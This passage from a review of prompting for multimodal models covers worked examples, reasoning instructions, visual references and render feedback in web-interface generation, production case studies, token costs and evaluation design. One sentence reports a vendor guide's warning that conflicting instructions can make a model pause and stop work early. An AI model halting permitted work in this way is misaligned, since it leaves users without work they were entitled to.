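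The two code measures are only rough guides because they count features of the code without opening the page at other widths. Also, a fixed position is sometimes right, such as for a close button in the corner of a window.

### How well the scores agree with people

Si and colleagues tested whether their five scores could predict which of two pages people would find more similar to the original. A formula combining the scores was right in 79.9% of new comparisons. Once the formula included the other four scores, higher text similarity counted slightly against a page. People apparently looked at layout and colour and paid little attention to wording, so they may miss errors such as a wrong phone number. Si and colleagues therefore advise against treating human preference as the only standard.

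CLIP similarity barely separates good pages from poor ones. *UI2Code^N* (2025) reports CLIP scores of 81.6 for GPT-5 and 77.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the Design2Code pages. A model judge, o4-mini, also rated each page's resemblance to the target from 0 to 100. On that scale, 89.7% of GPT-5's pages scored at least 80, compared with only 41.9% of Qwen's.

The same study compared its judges with people. On 100 randomly chosen pages, o4-mini agreed with people 92% of the time. On 80 hard pages, it approved 98% of those that people rated highly, but it also approved pages that people did not rate highly, and these made up nearly one in five of its approvals. Average scores were more consistent, since four different judges ranked the same four models in the same order. When the task was to choose which of two versions was closer to the target, o4-mini's agreement with people fell to 77%, while GPT-5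 agreed with them 85% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%.

Model judges do worse without a target picture. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected 654 pairs of pages that models had built from requests such as "build a book review page". Experts marked the better page in each pair or called a tie. The best model judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for human evaluators. The model judges often didn't recognise that two pages did the same thing in different ways, and they misjudged whether features worked.

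An agent that operated the pages agreed with the experts only 60.6% of the time, but it assessed each page separately, which is harder than comparing two. The best ordinary judge agreed with them 63.9% of the time when it also assessed pages separately, so the agent was only slightly worse.

Vague questions may explain part of the disagreement. In *WebVR* (2026), a detailed checklist raised judges' agreement with design experts from 64.0% to 86.7% when they saw both code and video. A checklist also helped Li and colleagues' human annotators, who agreed 65% of the time without one and about 90% with one. *ReLook* (2025) cites an earlier study in which judges and web developers agreed more than 90% of the time on specific qualities such as correct layout.

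Automatic scores also agree with human ratings more closely for some qualities than for others. *Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting* (2025) turns research papers into web pages. Its automatic scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.69 for readability and 0.22 for beauty, where 1 would be a perfect match. In *LongWebBench* (2026), the correlation was 0.83 overall and 0.60 for visual style. *AnimWeb-Bench* (2026), which covers animated pages, reports correlations of 0.67 to 0.74.

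Judges are more reliable when they assess a specific change. In *WebMMU* (2025), experts agreed with 91% of a judge's assessments of code edits, but correlations for layout, spacing and alignment on pages built from mock-ups were only 0.33 to 0.46. Xiao and colleagues found GPT-4o accurate as a judge on 95.5% of edits and 91.9% of repairs. A team can therefore rely more on a judge to check whether a button has turned blue than to decide which page is more attractive.

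### Three prompts on 484 real pages

Design2Code was the first benchmark for this task built from real web pages. Si and colleagues selected 484 of them, replaced the images with placeholders, and compared three prompts. The direct prompt contained a screenshot and a request for the code. The second added all the text from the page, so that the model didn't have to read it from the screenshot. In the third, self-revision, the model received the target screenshot, its code from the second prompt, and a screenshot of the resulting page, and tried to bring that page closer to the target. The table shows block-match scores. The hard pages are a separate set of 80.

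| Model | Direct | Page text supplied | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4V | 85.8 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.2 | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 80.2 | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 50.4 | 68.4 | 62.6 |
| Idefics2 8B | 46.7 | 23.6 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o, hard pages | 56.6 | 67.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hard pages | 61.7 | 75.1 | 71.9 |

Supplying the text helped when the model had trouble reading the page, either because the model was weak or because the page was long. GPT-4o could already read the ordinary pages, so the text added nothing there. Idefics2 did much worse with the longer prompts. Self-revision started from the second prompt's code, so its effect is the difference between the last two columns. For the commercial models, that difference was rarely more than about a point, apart from GPT-4o's gain and Claude's loss on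 hard pages.

People also compared GPT-4V's self-revised pages with the originals. They judged 49% of the pages similar enough to replace the original and 64% better designed, so they evidently considered some pages better designed but not similar enough to be replacements.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Advice on interface prompts often doesn't distinguish between different kinds of help. Worked examples and visual references are particularly easy to confuse because both may include pictures of web pages. A visual reference shows the page the model has to build, while a worked example shows a different page along with its code.

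| Change | What the model receives | Tested alone on interfaces? |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Another design with its finished code | No clean test |
| Reasoning instruction | A request to analyse the design before coding | Yes, with older models |
| Visual reference | A picture of the page to build | Partly, by adding it to design data or code |
| Render feedback | Screenshots or error messages from its own code | Partly, usually with several signals together |

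### Worked examples

Few studies have isolated the effect of few-shot examples on generated interfaces, and none of the studies described here compared the same prompt with and without solved designs. DesignBench includes a generic example of the framework's conventions in its prompts, but Xiao and colleagues never tested the prompts without it. *PSD2Code* (2025), which works from Photoshop files, tested a simpler prompt that left out the role, the output format and the constraints all at once.

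DesignBench shows that one generic example isn't enough to ensure working code. It has 900 tasks: 430 pages to build, 359 edits and 111 repairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code compiled for 95% of the React pages but only 69% of the Angular ones. Its average CLIP similarity was also lower for Angular, at 0.60 compared with 0.81 for React. The published scores suggest that pages that didn't compile counted as zero. If so, the pages that did compile averaged about 0.85 in React and 0.88 in Angular, and Claude's lower Angular score came from code that didn't compile.

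Interaction2Code comes closest to testing examples, by adding typical failures to the prompt and telling models to avoid them. The published rates fit a test of 55 interactions, of which GPT-4o implemented 46 with the warnings and 42 without them. Qwen2.5-VL-72B improved from 36 to 42 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only one, while the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 26 to 21. Warnings about mistakes may therefore help stronger models, but unlike solved designs, they don't show what finished code should look like.

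### Reasoning instructions and marked screenshots

Interaction2Code also tested a reasoning instruction by itself, on the task of reproducing interactions from screenshots taken before and after them. The reasoning prompt told the model to analyse the effect of the interaction, locate the element that triggers the interaction, and then write the code. A different prompt included red boxes around the relevant areas. The table shows the percentage of interactions that each model implemented.

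| Model | Direct | Reasoning steps | Red boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 34.5 | 19.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 47.9 | 43.1 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 65.2 | 73.8 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67.4 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 72.7 | 81.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.1 | 77.3 | 79.7 |

Reasoning steps helped two models and hurt four, while the boxes helped all but the smallest. This fits the earlier finding that written reasoning does little for a model that has trouble finding the relevant parts of an image, which the boxes mark.

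Reasoning looked more helpful in the human ratings than in the automatic scores. Four PhD students with web development experience checked whether each interaction worked exactly as intended, and reasoning steps improved the results for most models. Claude gained about three points over the direct prompt. The researchers say that the human ratings confirm the automatic scores, but for GPT-4o and Claude the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about whether reasoning helped. Perhaps the models produced fewer interactions with reasoning, but the ones they produced worked better.

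UI2Code^N, a model with 9 billion parameters, was trained to think before writing code. On Design2Code, 88.6% of its pages passed the judge with thinking and 85.5% without, a difference of about 15 pages out of 484. This provides little evidence about prompts for other models, since removing a step that a model has learned to rely on can itself hurt performance.

### Pictures, design data and existing code

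Gui and colleagues compared different inputs using one model, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5.

| Input | Similarity to design | Fixed positions, % | Descriptive element names, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.565 | 0.01 | 31.86 |
| Picture and page text | 0.568 | 0.01 | 29.67 |
| Design data | 0.680 | 5.01 | 21.46 |
| Design data and picture | 0.692 | 2.83 | 32.03 |

The design data made pages look much more like the original, but the model also copied coordinates from it. Adding a picture barely changed the appearance, but it nearly halved the share of fixed positions and brought back descriptive element names. The picture may show the model which elements belong together, making it depend less on the list of coordinates. When the researchers removed parts of the data, removing the images or the colours and other styles harmed appearance the most. Removing the information on how elements nest made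 layouts less flexible.

A screenshot adds little once the model has the page's code. Xiao and colleagues used a GPT-4o judge to score Claude 3.7 Sonnet's edits, which averaged 7.68 out of 10 when the model had only a screenshot and 8.43 when it had the code, with or without the screenshot. Models correctly identified visual faults only 27% of the time on average, so Xiao and colleagues recommend telling the model what is wrong and where.

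A written description can supply details that screenshots leave out. On ten pages from Interaction2Code that models had previously got wrong, GPT-4o's score for position was 0.40 with screenshots alone, 0.43 with only a written description of each interaction and 0.72 with both. Ten pages are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but a sentence such as "clicking the login button opens a window with two input boxes" would plausibly help, because a pair of screenshots may not make clear what triggered the change.

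### Feedback from the rendered page

1D-Bench tests whether models can improve a page after seeing how it turned out. It contains 204 designs from e-commerce work at Alibaba. Each comes with a picture and an export of the design data, which may contain errors, as real exports do. The model writes a React project in one round or revises it over several. If the project renders, the model gets a screenshot, a map of the differences from the target and a similarity score. If it doesn't, the model gets the error messages.

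| Model | Similarity: one round | Similarity: several | Rendered, %: one round | Rendered, %: several | Final score: one round | Final score: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.3 | 84.9 | 63.6 | 93.2 | 49.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 97.7 | 74.0 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.6 | 81.3 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 62.3 | 63.5 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

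GPT-5.2 gained 29 points, mostly because more of its code ran. If its pages had looked no better but 93.2% of them had rendered, its score would have been about 73, which accounts for 23 of the 29 points. Error messages may therefore have helped more than screenshots did, but this is uncertain because the study didn't test the two kinds of feedback separately. Gemini's pages all rendered in the first round. Further rounds made them look slightly better but broke a few, and its final score stayed the same.

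The results may also cover fewer than the benchmark's 204 designs. No whole number of successes out of 204 gives 63.6% or 97.7%, but the rates for GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini are all possible with 44 designs. If 44 were tested, Gemini's drop from 100% to 97.7% would be a single page, and the three models' final rates would be too close to show which is best. GPT-5.2's improvement, from 28 pages that rendered to 41, would still be substantial.

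Feedback helps only if the model can identify what is wrong and fix it. UI2Code^N uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge how often a model's revision brings a page closer to the target. On real web pages, GPT-5 succeeded 85% of the time and GPT-4o 26%. That may be why self-revision helped the older models in Design2Code so little.

Further revision also helps less as a page improves. UI2Code^N's pass rate on real pages rose from 66% after one round of revision to 74% after five, but on simpler synthetic pages it stopped rising after the second round. Revision improved 74.5% of pages that had scored below 80, but only 53.1% of those at 80 or above, so a system that revises automatically should keep the earlier version and compare the two.

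### Coding a page in parts

Long pages can be hard for a model because they contain many small details and need a lot of code. In DesignBench, GPT-4o's CLIP similarity fell from 0.84 on easy designs to 0.43 on hard ones. Xiao and colleagues recommend dividing large designs into smaller pieces, but they didn't test this.

*From Visual Widgets to UI Code* (2026) describes three of the systems that do this automatically. DCGen cuts the screenshot into segments, describes each one and reassembles the descriptions into code for the full page. LaTCoder writes code for each block of the image, then chooses between ways of putting the blocks together. LayoutCoder works out how elements relate and builds a tree of the layout to guide the code.

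*UICopilot* (2025) first predicts the rough structure of the page, then has GPT-4V write the details. Its visual scores were 23%, 27% and 48% higher than those of GPT-4V alone on three sets of pages, and they varied less from page to page. The gain can't come from a stronger coding model, because GPT-4V wrote the details in both cases. The full system also has a refinement step, which may account for part of the gain, but even without it UICopilot did better than GPT-4V on text, position, text colour and CLIP similarity.

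Dividing a page into stages takes more time, and if the first stage overlooks a button, later stages may never add it. On Design2Code's 80 hard pages, UI2Code^N reports that 45.0% of DCGen's pages passed its judge, at about 137 seconds each. ScreenCoder, which finds the elements, plans the layout and writes the code in separate steps, reached 80.0% in 66 seconds. UI2Code^N's own model, which writes whole pages, reached 88.6% in 40 seconds. That model was specially trained for this task, so the comparison doesn't show that dividing the page is a mistake for a general model. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their survey of 150 systems that working out an explicit structure works better than generating code directly from pixels.

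### Do examples make designs more alike?

A model may copy the style of a worked example as well as its format. If a website builder puts the same sample page in every prompt, with a dark header and three rounded cards, a florist and a law firm might both get dark headers and rounded cards. Researchers have observed similar copying in other tasks. Copying of visual style is plausible, but none of the studies described here measured it.

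*Secret MCP* (Jo, 2026) raises a related concern that when a prompt contains several visual references, a colour or component from one design may end up in the page meant to follow another. Jo built a tool that sends each reference to the model in a separate request. A test confirmed that the requests stayed separate, but it replaced the model with a stand-in that returned fixed text. The test therefore doesn't show how often styles mix when references share a prompt, or whether separating them makes the designs more distinct.

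Models may also tend towards uniform designs without being given any examples. Jo cites an experiment in which models could recognise an element that broke a page's pattern, yet replaced it with one that fitted. Si and colleagues suspect that people preferred many of GPT-4V's pages to the originals because the model had learned modern, popular design conventions. Reviewers may like each page that follows such conventions, even if the pages look much the same as a group.

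The usual scores would not show whether the examples make pages for different customers look alike, because they rate each page against its own target or against one competing page. A direct test would take briefs from very different customers, generate pages with and without the examples, and compare how similar the pages are across customers. It would also need to check whether each page suits its brief, since random designs would score well on variety alone. Some teams want uniformity, such as a company adding a settings page that should match the rest of its product.

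### OpenAI's advice on examples and references

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide says that GPT-5 can build web apps from one prompt, with "no examples needed". But the sample prompt includes a reasoning instruction, which tells the model to write a private list of quality criteria and improve its solution until it meets them. For work in large existing codebases, the guide recommends examples of reusable components and templates for common page layouts.

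The two recommendations suit different situations. Examples may add little for a new app, which has no conventions to follow, and could narrow the design. An existing product has conventions that the model can't guess. The low rates of component use in DesignBench are a reason to show the model which components exist, though none of these studies tested whether that raises the rate.

For GPT-6.2, OpenAI puts more emphasis on a visual reference. It suggests giving the model a picture from design software, or having the model create one with an image generator, and then asking the model to build the page, render it and refine it against the picture. It also advises developers who need a particular look to specify the kind of images and the typeface. One of its sample prompts includes an instruction to leave out decorative numbering, filler badges and headings that repeat what is already clear,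 which suggests that the model tends to add them.

OpenAI gives no figures for this advice. The results from 1D-Bench support rendering and refining in general, but they come from earlier models, and most of GPT-5.2's gain came from getting code to run. In all the experiments with references, models had to reproduce an existing design. These experiments don't show whether a picture the model generated itself leads to a better product, because a page can match a poor picture perfectly.

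A reference picture also shows the page at only one width. The bar with fixed coordinates would match a picture 375 pixels wide, so repeated rounds of refinement against that picture would not reveal the fault. To catch it, the developer has to render the page at other widths and tell the model how the layout should adapt.

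## What evidence comes from systems in actual use?

Nearly all the experiments so far, including those on interfaces, used inputs that researchers had chosen. A company wants to know whether examples or a reasoning instruction would improve results on the photographs and documents its own customers send, and by enough to cover the cost. The published evidence on this ranges from randomised tests to sales claims.

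A randomised comparison on live users can provide the strongest evidence. Software assigns each customer at random to one of two prompts, so a difference in sales or complaints between the groups comes from the prompt or from chance. An ablation on logged production inputs provides weaker evidence. The team runs the same inputs through both prompts and scores the answers, which isolates the effect of the prompt equally well but doesn't show how customers respond.

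Lin's case report, *Scaling Catalog Attribute Extraction with Multi-modal LLMs*, describes the system that the grocery company Instacart uses to extract product details, such as flavour, from text and images. Giving the model images as well as text raised recall by 10% for one detail, the number of sheets in a paper product. Teams can add worked examples to their prompts, but Lin doesn't compare prompts or report what the examples contributed.

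Claims by companies about products they make or sell are the weakest evidence. Hyperscience's *Out of the box to state of the art*, from a company that sells document-processing software, says that few-shot prompting "supercharges" models that read documents such as invoices. Such claims can suggest what to test, but they can't replace testing.

### Live tests compare whole systems

Companies run randomised tests of language models. In *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026), a property service used a model to reorder search results for some users but not others. Over a month and more than 200,000 recommendations, the click rate was 5.3% higher, in relative terms, for the reordered results. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a blind test at Google in September 2025 that compared Gemini with a version fine-tuned for the company's own work.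 Developers used the fine-tuned version more, and more of its code was kept.

Neither test shows what the prompt contributed, and both systems worked with text. No published live test appears to compare two prompts that differ only in their examples, or only in a reasoning instruction, for text or images. One reason may be that replaying logged inputs is quick, while a live test gives half the customers the worse prompt for weeks. The best available evidence therefore comes from ablations on real data.

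### Estimating weight from a product photograph

Meesho, an Indian online marketplace, uses few-shot prompts with images in production. *Grounded Multimodal In-Context Learning for Product Weight Estimation at Scale in E-commerce* (Singhal, Keshari and Yadav, 2026) describes the system, which estimates product weights so that the company can charge the right amount for shipping. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the product's photograph and description, and 50 examples from the same category, then picks one of 50 weights between 500 grams and 25 kilograms.

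Software first keeps only products with many deliveries, because a wrong weight would probably have led to a dispute by then. From these, it chooses 50 examples that match the mix of weights in the category. If 60% of spice racks weigh 2 kilograms, 30 of the 50 examples do too.

The researchers took examples from 12 months of data in 14 categories and tested the system on the following six months, using weights that staff had checked in warehouses.

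| Method | Exact weight chosen, % |
|---|---|
| Copy the weight of the most similar product | 36.42 |
| Average the five most similar products | 42.28 |
| Gemini, 50 random examples | 65.50 |
| Gemini, 50 matched examples | 73.81 |
| Gemini, matched examples, text only | 43.12 |
| Gemini, matched examples, images only | 51.45 |

Choosing the examples better added more than eight points, about as much as replacing GPT-4o mini (66.45%) with GPT-4o (73.89%), which cost roughly six times as much to run. The size of the gain from matching is surprising, because a random draw from the same pool should have about the right mix on average. Singhal and colleagues don't say whether the random examples also came only from frequently delivered products. If they didn't, some of the gain may come from more trustworthy labels.

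Accuracy rose quickly with the first few examples, but going from 50 to 100 added less than 0.5%. Cost and delay jumped at around 55 to 60 examples. The study tested no fewer than five examples, so it doesn't show how the model would perform without any.

When Meesho introduced the system in four categories, the share of weights that were exactly right rose from about 37% to about 71%, close to the offline result. Revenue lost per order through wrong shipping charges fell by 22%. This was a before-and-after comparison with manual estimates and rules of thumb, so it measures the effect of the whole system. The published figures for the period after the change show 71% of weights exactly right and 34% too low. These add up to more than 100%, so the two rates must cover different sets of orders, and the second may cover only heavier products.

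### Moderating posts by rule or by precedent

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with examples to prompting with written instructions on real posts from the social network Bluesky, many of which contained images. One prompt contained the platform's policy, about 3,000 words long. The other contained roughly a hundred examples, made up of ten past decisions for each type of violation and ten harmless posts. The table covers about 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Both missed posts and false alarms lower F1.

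| Model and guidance | Harmful posts found, % | Flags that were correct, % | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, policy | 67 | 55 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, examples | 67 | 53 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6, policy | 58 | 31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6, examples | 88 | 27 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 31B, policy | 67 | 42 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, examples | 92 | 31 | 0.47 |
| Bluesky's own system | 12 | 100 | 0.22 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of guidance work about equally well for the best models. Gemini's results were almost identical with either one. Harmful posts are rare, and the published rates are consistent with a sample containing only 24 of them. If there were 24, Gemini found 16 with either prompt, and the prompt with examples produced one more false alarm than the other.

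The other two models had similar F1 scores with the examples and with the policy, but their errors differed. With examples, Gemma found 22 harmful posts instead of 16, but its false alarms rose from about 22 to nearly 50. GPT-5.6 also found more harmful posts and raised more false alarms. A platform where people review every flag might prefer the examples, while one that removes posts automatically would probably prefer the policy.

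Using examples made labelling much slower and more expensive. Gemma took about 6.5 times as long per post. Labelling all 4,000 posts in the full benchmark with Gemini cost up to $49 with the policy and 2.7 times as much with examples. The cost increase for GPT-5.6 is unclear because the paper reports 32 times in its results section but about three times for both commercial models in its introduction.

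These results came from using the most typical posts for each type of violation as examples in the prompt. Choosing the past decisions most similar to each new post worked much worse, because the models then flagged too much, often as rude. This may be because a harmless post appeared in the prompt with dozens of similar posts that Bluesky had flagged, while the harmless examples were not chosen for similarity. The labels also weren't fully reliable. The researchers judged only 83.7% of a sample of Bluesky's flagged posts to be harmful, and capable models tend to follow wrong examples.

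A written policy is also easier to change than a few-shot prompt. If the platform decides to allow some kinds of nudity, someone can edit a sentence instead of finding new example decisions for the model to copy.

### Reasoning instructions in product catalogues

The most detailed industrial test of a chain-of-thought prompt used only text. In *Auto prompting without training labels*, Satyadharma, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2025) checked whether product details in Amazon's catalogue contradicted the product descriptions. They used 13,725 labelled cases, 1,577 of which had wrong details. The scores below are F1 for finding those errors.

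| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 67.37 | 61.00 |
| Reasoning steps and rules | 79.02 | 68.83 |
| The same, with a definition for the product type | 91.13 | 75.70 |

The reasoning prompt raised Claude's score by almost 12 points, but it also contained rules for each group of product details. The DeepSeek model reasons without being prompted to and still gained almost eight points, which suggests the rules caused much of the improvement.

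The last two prompts differ only in the definition, so comparing them shows its effect more clearly. For example, the catalogue listed a walking stick's "base material" as rubber. With the reasoning prompt, the model noted a wooden shaft and a steel spike and marked rubber as wrong. It could not have worked out what Amazon meant by "base" through reasoning alone. When the prompt defined the base as the part that touches the ground, the model found the rubber tip in the description.

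This result may not carry over to photographs, where the model has to recognise the rubber tip instead of quoting the words "rubber tip" from a description. Later reasoning steps seldom correct a misreading. In *いつ考え，いつ即答するか* ("When to think, when to answer at once"), Loem and Hashimoto tested chain-of-thought prompts on document images at the Japanese company Sansan. The prompts greatly improved performance on tasks that depended on reasoning, but barely improved it on those that depended on perception. Letting reasoning models reason for longer added little. They also tested a lightweight router that turns on reasoning only when a task seems to need it.

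Studies of applied systems show that the benefits of built-in thinking can be uneven. *SmartIntent* (2026) tested small models for controlling buildings. Thinking raised the share of valid outputs from the paper's own model by 0.8 percentage points, but increased response time by 118% and energy use by 152%. Gemma-4-E2B gained 12 points but took almost four times as long, while Qwen3.5-4B's share of valid outputs fell by 19.1 points.

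On *GMP* (2026), a content-moderation benchmark, turning on thinking lowered DeepSeek-v3.1's F1 from 0.57 to 0.47 and increased the average delay from 9.7 to 70 seconds. In *CRMAgent* (2025), which writes marketing messages for online shops, chain-of-thought prompting slightly helped the part that evaluates messages but hurt the part that writes them.

### Why a benchmark gain can vanish

Real inputs often differ from the test set in how common each answer is. On posts that Bluesky had already flagged, Gemini, GPT-5.6 and Gemma all scored between 0.91 and 0.93 with either kind of guidance. Flagging every post would also have scored 0.91, because most of them were harmful. A benchmark built from such posts would have hidden the false alarms that dominate the results on ordinary posts.

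Test documents may also be cleaner than customers' documents. On synthetic electricity bills, Gómez and Sánchez raised F1 from 78.39 to 90.10 by adding one example with labels marking each value. They had converted the bills to text, which lost anything printed in the margins or inside images, and they scored only the fields that remained. This scoring is fair for comparing prompts, but a customer would count the lost fields as errors. In live products that read photographs, the images can also be blurred or badly lit, which an extra example can't fix.

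Production prompts tend to grow as teams add rules for new cases. *Visual Information Extraction from Documents via Classification-Guided Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of handling 16 document types with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A single prompt with the instructions and examples for every type did substantially worse than first identifying the type and then sending only the matching prompt. The irrelevant material probably drew the model's attention away from the part that applied.

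Newer models handle long instructions better, but conflicting instructions still cause problems. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that unclear or conflicting guidance in a file can make GPT-6 Astra pause and stop work early. A prompt that helps one model can also work less well for another. In *Performance of large language models in the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2026), a long prompt with definitions and a decision procedure helped Claude and Gemini on one diagnostic scale, while a short prompt worked better for the GPT models.

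Software around the model can also remove the gains from prompting. If a product limits replies to 200 tokens and the prompt makes the model write 600 tokens of reasoning first, the reply is cut off before the answer. If the software already forces every reply into a valid format, few-shot examples can't improve the format, which was their main benefit on some benchmarks.

### Examples or an enforced schema

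Software usually enforces a schema as the model writes, by blocking every token that would break the required format. Meesho's schema allows only a whole number from the list of 50 weights, so the model can't reply "about two kilos", whereas examples in the prompt would only make the right format more likely.

Schema enforcement also makes results easier to interpret. Meesho's system enforced a schema for both the random and the matched examples, so the eight-point difference between them can't be due to format. The examples must have helped the model choose a better weight.

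Where no schema is available, a clear instruction may be enough. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested Phi-3.5-mini, a small text model, on labelling online comments. With no examples and no system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), nearly every reply had the wrong format. Adding up to four examples fixed many of them. With a system prompt, almost every reply was valid even without examples, and adding examples barely changed accuracy.

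Instructions don't always work. In *Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models for Medical VQA* (2025), a Llama 4 model answered questions about wounds and mostly failed to produce structured output despite explicit instructions. A few examples improved the format, but the advice remained generic. A schema would have fixed the format without improving the advice. Retrieving similar past cases made the advice more specific and raised its overlap with the reference answers from 23.50 to 43.31.

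Fine-tuning can also make a model reply in the required format, if a team has enough labelled documents. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,998 documents and tested it on 750 others. The fine-tuned model gave no unreadable replies and reached an F1 of 0.985, higher than any commercial model scored without examples. The documents followed templates, which makes them easier to learn than invoices from thousands of suppliers.

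A schema can itself cause errors. If the total on an invoice is illegible and the schema requires a number, the model has to write one. Developers can prevent this by allowing an empty value and stating when to use it. An example in which the total is illegible and the field is left empty would show the model that this is acceptable.

### What four image examples cost

If each invoice photograph takes 1,800 tokens, four image examples add 7,200 input tokens to every request. Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million input tokens reused through prompt caching, and $50 per million output tokens.

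In the table, the basic request has 2,000 input tokens for the new invoice and the instructions, and 20 output tokens for the answer. These counts exclude any thinking the model does at its lowest setting.

| Request | Cost per invoice, cents | Cost of 100,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 2.10 | $2,100 |
| With four examples, no caching | 9.30 | $9,300 |
| With four examples, cached | 2.82 | $2,820 |
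| With 600 extra reasoning tokens | 5.10 | $5,100 |
| With cached examples and extra reasoning | 5.82 | $5,820 |

The examples more than quadruple the bill without caching and add about a third to it with caching. When caching was new, Willison (2024) quoted a recommendation that developers could add many examples with "basically zero cost/latency increase", but the added third makes this somewhat optimistic for images.

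Whether these methods save money depends on the cost of an error. If correcting a misread invoice costs a dollar, uncached examples save money only if they prevent more than 7.2 errors per 100 invoices. The threshold is 0.72 errors for cached examples and three for the extra reasoning.

Caching works only when the beginning of the prompt is identical across requests. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put reused content first, which means placing the examples before the new invoice. Choosing different examples for every invoice gives up most of the saving. Stored copies also expire. The GPT-6 guide uses a 30-minute lifetime setting, so a business that receives one invoice an hour may never reuse a copy. The guide also tells developers to check the billing for cache writes, which the table leaves out, and warns that changing the reasoning effort on a request can prevent reuse.

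Reasoning usually adds more delay than examples do, because a model can process input tokens together but has to write reasoning tokens one after another. At 100 tokens per second, 600 reasoning tokens take six seconds. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system that wrote about 2,840 reasoning tokens per case. Its developers trained it to use ten internal tokens that it never turns into words instead, and the recommendations were about as good. This method requires training, so a developer who can only edit the prompt can't use it.

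The choice of model can matter more than either kind of prompt. Lin reports that a cheaper model at Instacart gave similar quality on simple product details at 70% lower cost, but its accuracy dropped by 60% on difficult ones. The system also prompts the model to check whether each extracted value is correct and sends doubtful values to a person, so the company doesn't have to pay for human review of every product.

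A team can also pay for examples once instead of in every request. At Amazon, Satyadharma and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet six handwritten instructions as examples and had it write new ones for 12,046 combinations of product type and detail. This cost about $117 in total, or just under one cent per combination. The instructions averaged 113 tokens, which would add about a tenth of a cent to a request at Claude Fable 5's input price. Replacing examples with written instructions works when words can express what the examples show, as with "base material". It would be harder for Meesho, whose examples show how heavy a steel rack looks.

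## How can a team tell whether a prompt change helped?

Published results can suggest which prompts to try, but a prompt's effect varies so much between models and inputs that a team has to test each change on its own model and inputs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test set as a sample from all the questions someone might have asked. A company that reads invoices, for example, tests a prompt on a sample of them to estimate how well it will work on next month's.

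### Setting up the comparison

A sound comparison changes the prompt and nothing else:

1. Fix the model version and every other setting. Model makers offer dated versions called snapshots, and OpenAI warns that even snapshots from one family can give different results.
2. Draw inputs at random from real use, and have a person record the correct answer for each one before seeing any replies.
3. Split the inputs into a tuning set, for writing and adjusting prompts, and a final test set that nobody looks at until the prompts are finished.
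4. Run every prompt on the same inputs several times, in mixed order, so that a bad hour on the server affects all the prompts alike.
5. Score the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. Written reasoning gives the prompt away, so remove it first where possible.

The final test set guards against choosing a prompt that scored well by chance. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on 200 invoices, and each prompt's true accuracy across all invoices is 80%. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 84% on average. This overestimate is smaller if the prompts fail on the same invoices, but the team still needs new invoices to get a fair estimate of the chosen prompt's accuracy.

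Similar inputs can end up in both the pilot set and the test set without anyone noticing. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics question into many variants. After a first attempt to separate the pilot and test data, most of the pilot's roughly 35 original questions still appeared in the test data as other variants. If a product has to read invoices from new suppliers, all the invoices from one supplier should go into the same set.

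### Four prompts, with reasoning effort kept separate

Separating the effect of examples from that of a reasoning instruction takes four prompts. This table shows invented accuracy figures:

| | No reasoning instruction | Reasoning instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 80% | 84% |
| Examples | 85% | 83% |

Here, adding examples to the plain prompt raises the score by five points, but adding them to a prompt that asks for reasoning lowers it by one point. A team that tested only the plain and combined prompts would see a three-point gain and miss the best option, which is examples alone. This result is plausible because examples that end in a bare answer can make a model less likely to reason.

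Reasoning effort should be a separate factor because it changes how much the model reasons, regardless of the prompt. Running the four prompts at low and medium effort gives eight combinations. If the model always reasons, results in the "no reasoning instruction" column still reflect its built-in reasoning. In its GPT-6.2 guide, OpenAI tells developers who had set effort to "none" or "minimal" to use "low" instead.

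At the invoice prices worked out earlier for Claude Fable 5, running all four prompts on an invoice costs about 16 cents. Five runs on 500 invoices would cost about $400 at one effort level, and paying people to check the 500 correct answers may cost more.

Eight combinations allow 28 pairwise comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would look significant even if all eight were equally good. The team should therefore choose its main comparison in advance and adjust the threshold for any others. When *evalci* (2026) applied this kind of correction to a public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

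### Is 88 out of 195 better than 84?

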